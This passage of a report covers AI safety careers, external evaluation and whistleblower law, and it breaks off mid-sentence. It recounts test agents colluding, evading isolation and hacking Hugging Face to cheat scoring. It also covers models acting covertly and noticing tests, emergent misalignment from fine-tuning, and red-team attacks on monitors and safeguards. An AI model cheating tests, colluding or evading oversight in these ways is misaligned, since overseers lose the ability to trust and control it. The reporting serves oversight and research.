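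Another of Anthropic's measures, which may matter more, is to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company is doing this as an experiment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Lifland estimates that keeping this rule while AI increasingly speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In Lifland's model, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

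By this estimate, an employee who raised the chance of the six-week delay by one percentage point would have postponed dangerous capabilities by about 36 minutes on average. If the same person's research brought those capabilities forward by an hour, the net effect would be that they arrived about 24 minutes sooner.

Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to projects that include alignment. Over six weeks, a hundred people do as much work as one person does in nearly twelve years. McAleese counted only 40 safety staff at Anthropic in 2025, so the transfer could remain important after the delay ends if those people stay in their new jobs.

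Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Better evidence may come in January, since Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). A second delay would be a bigger sacrifice than the first and harder to explain as a scheduling coincidence.

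At best, one company acting alone can give everyone a little more time and make its own models somewhat safer. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei doesn't go that far, but he too wants laws that bind his competitors. An employee who hopes to slow AI down may therefore achieve more by strengthening the company's support for such laws than by winning another six-week delay.

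### What the job does to the employee

Working for a company can restrict what a person says, even after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Anthropic also once had secret non-disparagement agreements, but has since dropped them.

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith settled that the company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but that he can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expected confidentiality, informal pressure and lack of time to interfere with his writing. If they stopped him from doing roughly the public writing he wanted to do, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

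Pay creates a different problem, because companies usually give staff shares that they receive only if they stay for several years, an arrangement called "golden handcuffs". Employees who own shares also lose money if they persuade the company to do something safe but expensive. Carlsmith planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value. A reader asked why he would take shares at all, since someone who judges whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it isn't. Carlsmith had admitted that the shares might still distort his judgment. Refusing them, or promising them to charity in advance, would reduce that risk further. Owning shares can also make employers that value independence, such as governments and third-party evaluators, more hesitant to hire someone later.

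People can adopt their colleagues' views without being argued into them. Lotz reports that some Anthropic employees have come to agree that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei rejects the idea and disputes the reporting. It isn't clear whether working at Anthropic changed these people's minds or the company hired people already inclined to think so, and an employee could not easily tell either.

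Carlsmith published his main views before he joined, so he and others can see if they shift. He declined to promise that they wouldn't, because his colleagues might turn out to be right. Anyone can copy this method by writing a dated page on how large they think the risks are and what would change their mind. 80,000 Hours also recommends keeping friends whose income doesn't depend on the company, and spending some working time with an outside research group if the employer allows it.

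### Choosing between two offers

The main alternatives to a company job are government institutes, research nonprofits, think tanks and universities. They usually pay less and offer less access to models, but their staff can speak more freely and their work is less likely to speed up capabilities. The difference in access may be shrinking, since Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees.

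Suppose a researcher has offers from a company's alignment team and a nonprofit. The numbers here are invented. After allowing for who else might fill each post, she expects to add 100 points of safety a year at the company and 70 at the nonprofit. Her research would also help capabilities, so she subtracts 20 points for the company and 5 for the nonprofit. That leaves 80 points a year at the company and 65 at the nonprofit.

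She then considers what might go wrong. She sees a 40% chance that after one year the company will dissolve her team and move her to work on more capable products, where she would do 60 points of net harm a year. She assumes that she could still get the nonprofit job at that stage. Over two years, her options look like this:

| Plan | First year | Second year if the team survives (60%) | Second year if it doesn't (40%) | Expected total |
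|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the nonprofit | 65 | 65 | 65 | 130 |
| Join the company and leave if the team goes | 80 | 80 | 65 | 154 |
| Join the company and stay whatever happens | 80 | 80 | −60 | 104 |

Joining the company is the best choice if she would leave and the worst if she wouldn't. On these numbers, she should accept its offer only if she is more than 52% sure that she would leave. She should be honest with herself about how much money leaving would cost her. If the company offers her $1.2 million in shares, in equal yearly parts over four years, she would give up $900,000 by leaving after the first year.

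She should also check her guess about how much her alignment research would advance capabilities. If that effect subtracted 40 points a year instead of 20, the company plan would be worth only 122 points even if she were certain to leave, and the nonprofit would be the better choice. Before deciding, she could ask former members of the team what the company did with their results and how many of them ended up in product work.

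### Conditions for leaving

A resolution to leave "if things get bad" is too vague, because things usually get worse gradually. The researcher in the example could write down conditions that a friend would be able to check:

- The company moves her to work that mainly increases capabilities, and does not move her back within three months.
- It trains or releases a model before finishing a safety test that its own policy requires.
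- It twice blocks her from publishing safety results without giving a security reason.
- She has not changed a decision, a safeguard or a published finding in the past year.
- Another employer offers her work that she believes would do more good.

The last condition may be the most likely to apply. Carlsmith expected that if he left Anthropic, it would probably be because he could do better work elsewhere, not because he had come to think the job was wrong.

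She should give the list to someone outside the industry, agree on dates to review it together, and save enough to live on while she looks for another job. If she later wants to relax a condition, she should have to persuade that person first. She needn't resign automatically when a condition is met, since Shlegeris's argument implies that the last few safety staff at a careless company may be the hardest to replace. But if she stays, she should be able to say what she still expects to change there, and by when.

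## Doing safety research outside the companies

Outside researchers can study any model that the public can download or pay to use. To study an unreleased model, or how a company supervises its models, they need the company's permission. The kinds of work therefore differ a good deal in what they require:

| Kind of work | What it requires | Who does it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on open-weight models, which anyone can download | Programming skill and rented computing power | Universities, nonprofits, independent researchers | Universities, governments, philanthropists |
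| Research on companies' models through paid or granted access | A customer account, or permission for deeper access | The same groups | Usually the researchers' funders; some companies give free credits |
| Pre-release testing | An invitation, a confidentiality agreement and secure equipment | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, government institutes | Philanthropists and taxpayers; companies also offer payment |
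| Audits of company practice | Internal documents and interviews with staff | METR; Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture | Philanthropists fund METR; commercial auditors normally charge the client |
| Incident investigation | Records of what the models did, and staff who will answer questions | METR, Redwood Research | Philanthropists |

Researchers have the most freedom with open-weight models. They can retrain a model, examine its internal computations and let others repeat the experiment. A student can do useful work on a small model with one rented graphics processor. But the companies keep their best models closed, and results from open models may not hold for those. Paying customers can test stronger models, but they usually can't see the internals, and the company can retire a model halfway through a study.

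Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside groups early versions to test, some with fewer safeguards. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company sometimes asks outsiders to check its methods instead of running their own tests, because few could afford to repeat its experiments.

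Tests just before release come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that companies use models internally long before they sell them, and that the risk depends partly on how well staff monitor the models. Auditors therefore examine the company as well as the model. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its models might sabotage its work, Anthropic shared unredacted internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees.

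### Findings that needed no special access

Some of the most useful outside research tests what companies and their customers already believe. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of the tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers thought it was making them faster, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Those tools are now long out of date, and so is the 19% figure. But the trial still shows that people can misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work, which matters when companies estimate how much AI is accelerating research.

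The same year, Jan Betley and colleagues, several of them at the nonprofit Truthful AI, used OpenAI's paid retraining service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The retrained model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as recommending that AI enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The team found a similar effect in open-weight models. Their finding led OpenAI's researchers to look for the cause, using their own access to GPT-4o's internals.

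### Findings that needed access

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, less than two months before the attack on Hugging Face. For the report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge (METR's *Progress Report*, 2026).

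Access also lets outsiders test whether a company would catch such agents. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and two people, one from METR and one from Redwood, later spent three weeks on OpenAI's. METR reports that both exercises uncovered several weaknesses that the companies had missed.

In a 2025 experiment, Apollo and OpenAI trained models to reason about a written set of rules against deception before acting. Across 26 kinds of test, OpenAI's o3 model took secret actions in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% after it. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which explained part of the improvement. Apollo could not have run this experiment as a customer, because it needed OpenAI to train the models.

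### What companies publish and what they leave out

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, is the best comparison of company and university publishing. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of these, or about 12%, as work on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release. They paid less attention to problems that appear once people use the models, and Strauss and colleagues found large gaps in research on health care, finance, misinformation and addictive features.

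Oscar Delaney and colleagues used a narrower definition of safety in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). They found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Few or none covered the safety of many AI agents interacting, deliberately building misaligned models to study, or designing models to be safe from the start. Delaney's team also thought the companies had little commercial reason to fill these gaps.

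Companies may do research that they don't publish, and counting papers gives important and trivial ones equal weight. Both counts also end before the latest models were released. Still, neglecting interactions between agents looks like a mistake after July 2026.

Specialists had already ranked that topic highly. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists which areas of research would significantly reduce severe harm and which would make measurable progress with an extra $10 million over two years. All but one of the specialists named at least one area that met both conditions. The areas they rated most promising were mainly in testing and monitoring, which small groups can do. Eight areas seemed important but too difficult to advance with that much money, including securing model weights and understanding models' internal reasoning. The ranking is only a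 rough guide, because 90% of those invited didn't complete the survey and some top-rated areas had just three or four ratings.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and worked together to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face to find clues about how the test would be scored.

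*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by investigators from METR and Redwood, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group. They didn't need to cheat so elaborately, because OpenAI wasn't using the check they were trying to fool.

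OpenAI had missed several warnings. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board as early as late May, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

The investigators took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI limited their review mainly to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They did not examine earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. It cut some details of how the main model was trained, although the investigators said all important cuts were marked.

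The investigators also had far too much text to read in six days, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the attackers. They made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and the investigators couldn't rule out that they had lied. The estimate of how many attacking agents took part is fairly reliable, because the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts. Their account of what the attacking agents were thinking is less certain.

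In the week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR proposed that companies log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes and doesn't let airlines choose which days it studies. The reader also wanted a law to compel this access if companies refused.

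### Has Altman kept his promise?

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). Sam Altman responded by promising independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to OpenAI.

In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations asked companies to give evaluators the same access as senior staff who assess similar risks, including private conversations with employees. They also asked that evaluators control what they write, and that companies remove only sensitive material, within a time limit.

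On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its own in detail:

| Organisation | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice (six people, four months) | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees say |
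| Goodfire | Study models' internals to find problems in training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour (six weeks) | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |

OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise so far. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). These limits may determine what the evaluators can conclude. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)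 reports a warning that Apollo may be unable to tell whether the models can act against users.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. OpenAI has some reason for caution, since evaluators can be hacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for accessing public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The risk of hacking might justify making evaluators work on OpenAI's premises and computers, but it doesn't explain why they need approval to talk to people there.

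Anthropic appears to have gone further. It began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and METR will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI could still catch up, since it and Transluce plan a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused during the pilot, giving the public a basis for comparison.

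### California's auditing laws

These arrangements depend on the companies' goodwill unless a law requires them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on auditing. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only those on the register may carry out certain audits (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared a patchwork of state rules. OpenAI supported both, but backed the auditing bill only "at the 11th hour", according to Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026).

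The new laws mostly regulate who may audit. They could stop companies from hiring an unqualified auditor who will approve anything, but the register of auditors may not exist for another two years. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stronger bill that would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year.

In December, some California lawmakers proposed going further with the Assure Act, which would place independent auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). If it passes, a company could no longer end an audit by withdrawing an invitation.

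### How outsiders lose their independence

Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be gentle. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, publishes a standard for independence called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard can't remove this pressure, because the company still controls future access. METR is a partial counterexample, since it has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic and OpenAI and both have invited it back. But the companies did so while the public and Congress were watching closely. At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including METR's contact for the Hugging Face investigation. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut outsiders' access.

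Confidentiality terms can do similar damage without anyone hiding a result outright. Contracts that OpenAI published in 2025 required outside testers to get written approval before publishing, and treated even their own terms as confidential. The 2026 terms are better. OpenAI can't remove one of Apollo's findings simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce will give its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee, but not to the public.

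Financial independence is harder to maintain. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, but says payment never depends on the results. METR and Transluce declined payment for their OpenAI work, which they could afford to do because they have philanthropic funding. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that many of the Forum's members depend on the same small circle of donors. It also points out that AEF-1 lets those donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor with shares can't edit a report, so this seems less serious than being paid by the company under review. But a large funder can decide which groups survive. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving to the research group in October 2026 alone.

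People also move between AI companies and outside groups. Page Hedley, who runs the standards group Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo and later worked on alignment evaluations at OpenAI. Experience inside a company helps an evaluator know where to look, so banning all former employees would exclude some of the best candidates. An evaluator who hopes for a job at the company next year is a greater danger. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 doesn't check for recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the company's own protocols do include disclosures and cooling-off periods.

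A company might also buy the whole evaluator. OpenAI reportedly considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

Readers of an outside evaluation should therefore check who chose its scope, who paid for it, which requests the company refused, and whether the company could block publication. If the evaluators don't disclose this, readers have little reason to rely on a claim that the evaluation was independent.

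### Getting started as a researcher

You can learn the basics before leaving your current job. BlueDot Impact runs part-time online courses on AI safety. ARENA runs an intensive engineering course in London and puts its exercises online for free. After a course, you can repeat a published experiment on a small open-weight model, then change one thing about the experiment. This costs little money and gives a future mentor or funder some evidence of what you can do.

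The best-known fellowship is MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for about three months and pays them a stipend. Recent rounds have accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. In a 2024 survey of people who took part between 2021 and 2023, only 46% replied, and 78% of those who did were working on alignment or control. If none of the people who didn't reply were doing such work, the share among all participants would be about 36%. Many participants might have found safety jobs without MATS, since it selects people who are already strong candidates.

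Companies run fellowships too. Anthropic reported that more than 80% of the first group in its Fellows programme produced a paper and more than 40% later joined the company full time. These figures are impressive for someone who wants a job at Anthropic, but someone who wants to evaluate the company from outside has reason to ask what the other fellows did next.

Independent researchers can apply for grants from Coefficient Giving or the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports small projects. A proposal for three to six months of work on one question is easier to judge than a plan to "work on alignment". Working alone is difficult, so applicants should arrange regular criticism from an experienced researcher before quitting a job.

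### What a non-specialist can do

Anyone can report harm involving AI to the AI Incident Database, which is run by a nonprofit. Since January 2026, people have also been able to report "critical safety incidents" at frontier developers to California's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers serious events, such as a model causing injury after escaping its developer's control, but not an offensive chatbot answer. A useful report includes the date, the product, the exact words typed, the full response and any harm that followed. Details that would help criminals are best sent privately to the company first.

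Taking part in public testing events requires patience more than technical training. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,200 people tried to make chatbots misbehave, for instance by getting them to reveal a hidden credit card number or state false information. They succeeded in about 15% of roughly 17,000 conversations. In a 2025 online contest run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, participants launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 of the attacks worked, and every agent broke its rules at least some of the time.

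Companies also pay people who find flaws in their AI systems, but most people are unlikely to earn much this way. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to get past a new safeguard meant to block questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Anthropic paid four of them a total of $55,000, or about $15 for each hour the whole group spent.

Even so, the contest produced a single method that defeated every level of the test, and Anthropic's staff had not found one. People who want to try should first read the scheme's rules, which specify the systems they may attack, because testing anything else may be illegal. They should also check whether they may publish a flaw after the company has fixed it.

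## Petitioning, resigning and reporting wrongdoing as an employee

Employees of a frontier company can notice dangers that a visiting evaluator would miss, but they can lose their jobs for acting on what they see. A worried employee can raise the concern internally, organise colleagues, report to a regulator, resign, or speak publicly. Each step is usually harder to undo than the one before, though an anonymous report to a regulator may be safer than a signed petition.

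### Raising a concern internally

The safest first step is a written complaint about a specific broken rule. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has been in force since January 2026 and requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company skipped a test that its framework requires, an employee can report a violation of the law rather than just an opinion that the release is reckless. California protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a manager.

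SB 53 also makes these companies provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks. The company must send the person who reported a monthly update and show the reports to its officers and directors every quarter, except those a report accuses. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but is protected from retaliation only with "reasonable cause" to believe the report. Someone who reports a hunch may therefore have no claim if their name leaks and the company retaliates.

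Retaliation is also hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 helps somewhat, because once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

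Companies rarely publicise the complaints that changed their minds, so outsiders can't tell how often this step works.

### Organising colleagues

The largest petition by AI employees so far is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 people at frontier companies have signed since July. They warned that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

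Signing carried little risk. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed the letter, and that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they asked nothing of their own employers. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but added that he would like companies to start designing mechanisms for pacing AI before the government gets involved.

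Sceptics have long suspected AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that President Trump, whose government the signatories wanted to help, dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" that September. Others want much more than the letter requested. Senator Bernie Sanders said the same month that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

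In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped the promise, which was a company policy it could change without asking its staff. By then Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In 2024 it fired about 50 people, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

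In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Curi reports that employees also take some credit for moving OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with legislators in several states, including on a transparency bill in Illinois. OpenAI attributes its positions to how fast its technology is advancing. Curi's sources add that executives were adapting to a political backlash, so the researchers probably weren't the only cause, and Brockman could still reverse his decision.

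The law protects petitioners unevenly. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but generally not managers. It may not cover a petition about national AI policy. California also forbids employers to control their workers' political activity by threatening to fire them. This ban probably protects workers who sign an appeal to the government, but not those who occupy an office.

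### Reporting to a regulator

A whistleblower is a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an employer to an authority or the public. The law protects only some of these reports, depending on who makes them, what they contain and who receives them.

In California, any employee can report a suspected violation of the law to the authorities. Since SB 53 took effect, such violations have included a developer's failure to report a critical safety incident within 15 days and a large developer's misleading statements about how it follows its safety framework. Only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a danger that breaks no law. LawAI thinks this group probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, but a court may have to decide.

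The danger must be a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. These rules would probably apply to some typical cases as follows:

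| What the worker does | Does California protect it? |
|---|---|
| An engineer tells the state attorney general that the company hid a critical safety incident | Yes, if the engineer has reasonable cause to believe it |
| A safety researcher tells the attorney general that a model could escape and kill hundreds of people | Yes, with reasonable cause, even if the company has broken no law |
| A salesperson makes the same report | Probably not, because the salesperson is not a covered employee |
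| A safety researcher reports a danger that might kill 20 people | Not unless the company has also broken a law |
| A contractor who tests models reports a catastrophic risk | Probably not, because the law covers only employees |
| A safety researcher gives the evidence to a newspaper or a nonprofit | No, because SB 53 protects reports only to certain officials and colleagues |

Even a protected report may achieve little. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when a company has broken no law. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, a trivial amount for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue. The employee can also sue for damages. A commentary in Bloomberg Government argues that people will stay silent unless the law gives them a way to recover what they lose by speaking up.

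There is little evidence yet on whether employees use these protections. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of reports from covered employees.

The original version of New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, also protected employees and contractors who reported safety concerns. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that removed these protections, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Reed Smith tells employers that they will have to notify staff of their rights under the Act, but it cites an earlier bill number and may be describing the old version.

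New York's general whistleblower law partly makes up for the loss. It covers contractors as well as employees, and protects reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. Workers normally have to try to tell their employer first. For someone worried about a risk to 20 people, this older law is better than California's new one. In September, the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

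The European Union protects a wider group, including contractors, former staff, job applicants and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and the European AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool. A report must concern a breach of the law, but ignoring a serious danger may count as one, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. Most frontier company staff work outside the EU, so these rules are of limited use to them.

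The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector workers who report AI dangers. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger is legal. More than 20 public interest groups urged Congress to pass it that June, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. A year later, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. The proposals were still pending in August 2026. That month, Sayidali and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government in advance about the Hugging Face attack.

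Employees of publicly traded companies, which have included Anthropic since November 2026, can also report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that their employer misled investors, for instance about its safety practices. If the report leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC can pay the whistleblower 10–30% of the money collected.

Anyone considering reporting wrongdoing outside the company should see an employment lawyer first. Federal trade-secret law lets employees disclose secrets in confidence to a lawyer or a government official to report a suspected violation, but not to a journalist. Employees should keep dated notes of what they saw and whom they told, but copying company documents to a personal account could give the company a legitimate reason to fire them.

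### Resigning

People who resign give up their access to the company's models and their voice in its decisions. They lose any shares they haven't yet earned, and a foreign worker on a common type of US visa generally has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. California voids most non-compete agreements, so people who resign there can usually work for a rival, though their duty of confidentiality continues.

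Under the non-disparagement agreements that OpenAI used until May 2024, employees could lose even shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign one, and the company backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public.

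Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left after only four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. Giving up these shares made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, since he no longer gained from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owned shares in its rival OpenAI, where he had worked before.

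A quieter option is to move to an organisation that watches the companies. Joe Benton, previously at Anthropic, and Josh Engels, previously at Google DeepMind, both went to METR in 2026. Such a move may improve safety even without publicity, because the researcher keeps working on the problem with more independence, but some of the gain is lost if a less careful person takes the old job. Someone who resigns without a useful next job or anything new to tell the public may simply leave the company with one fewer person pushing for safety.

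### Speaking publicly

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon was mostly making a prediction. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he feared the pressure to race would force it to. SB 53 would not have protected the posts, because he addressed them to the public rather than to an official or a manager.

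Colleagues who stayed made the warning more credible, because the public can't dismiss them as disgruntled former staff. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Current employees who say such things risk their jobs.

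Soon afterwards, Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown. OpenAI pledged to slow development, and on 29 September leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump. But Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Companies also disclosed new break-ins by their agents that month, including into government websites, so the promises can't be credited to Coxon's posts alone.

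Timing probably helped him. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers had publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026, but their resignations didn't set off anything like the events of September. Coxon spoke less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, when the public had a recent example of the danger. Others who resign in protest can't count on reaching 100 million readers.

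An employee planning to go public can make their statement more useful by separating what they saw from what they expect. Journalists and investigators can check a specific claim, such as that a test was skipped. But a specific claim is also more likely to expose the employee to a lawsuit over confidential information, so they should report it to a regulator first if they can.

### The OpenAI dismissals

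On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

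The researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking information to the press about a new model design that would be harder to monitor, and gave an account of each case:

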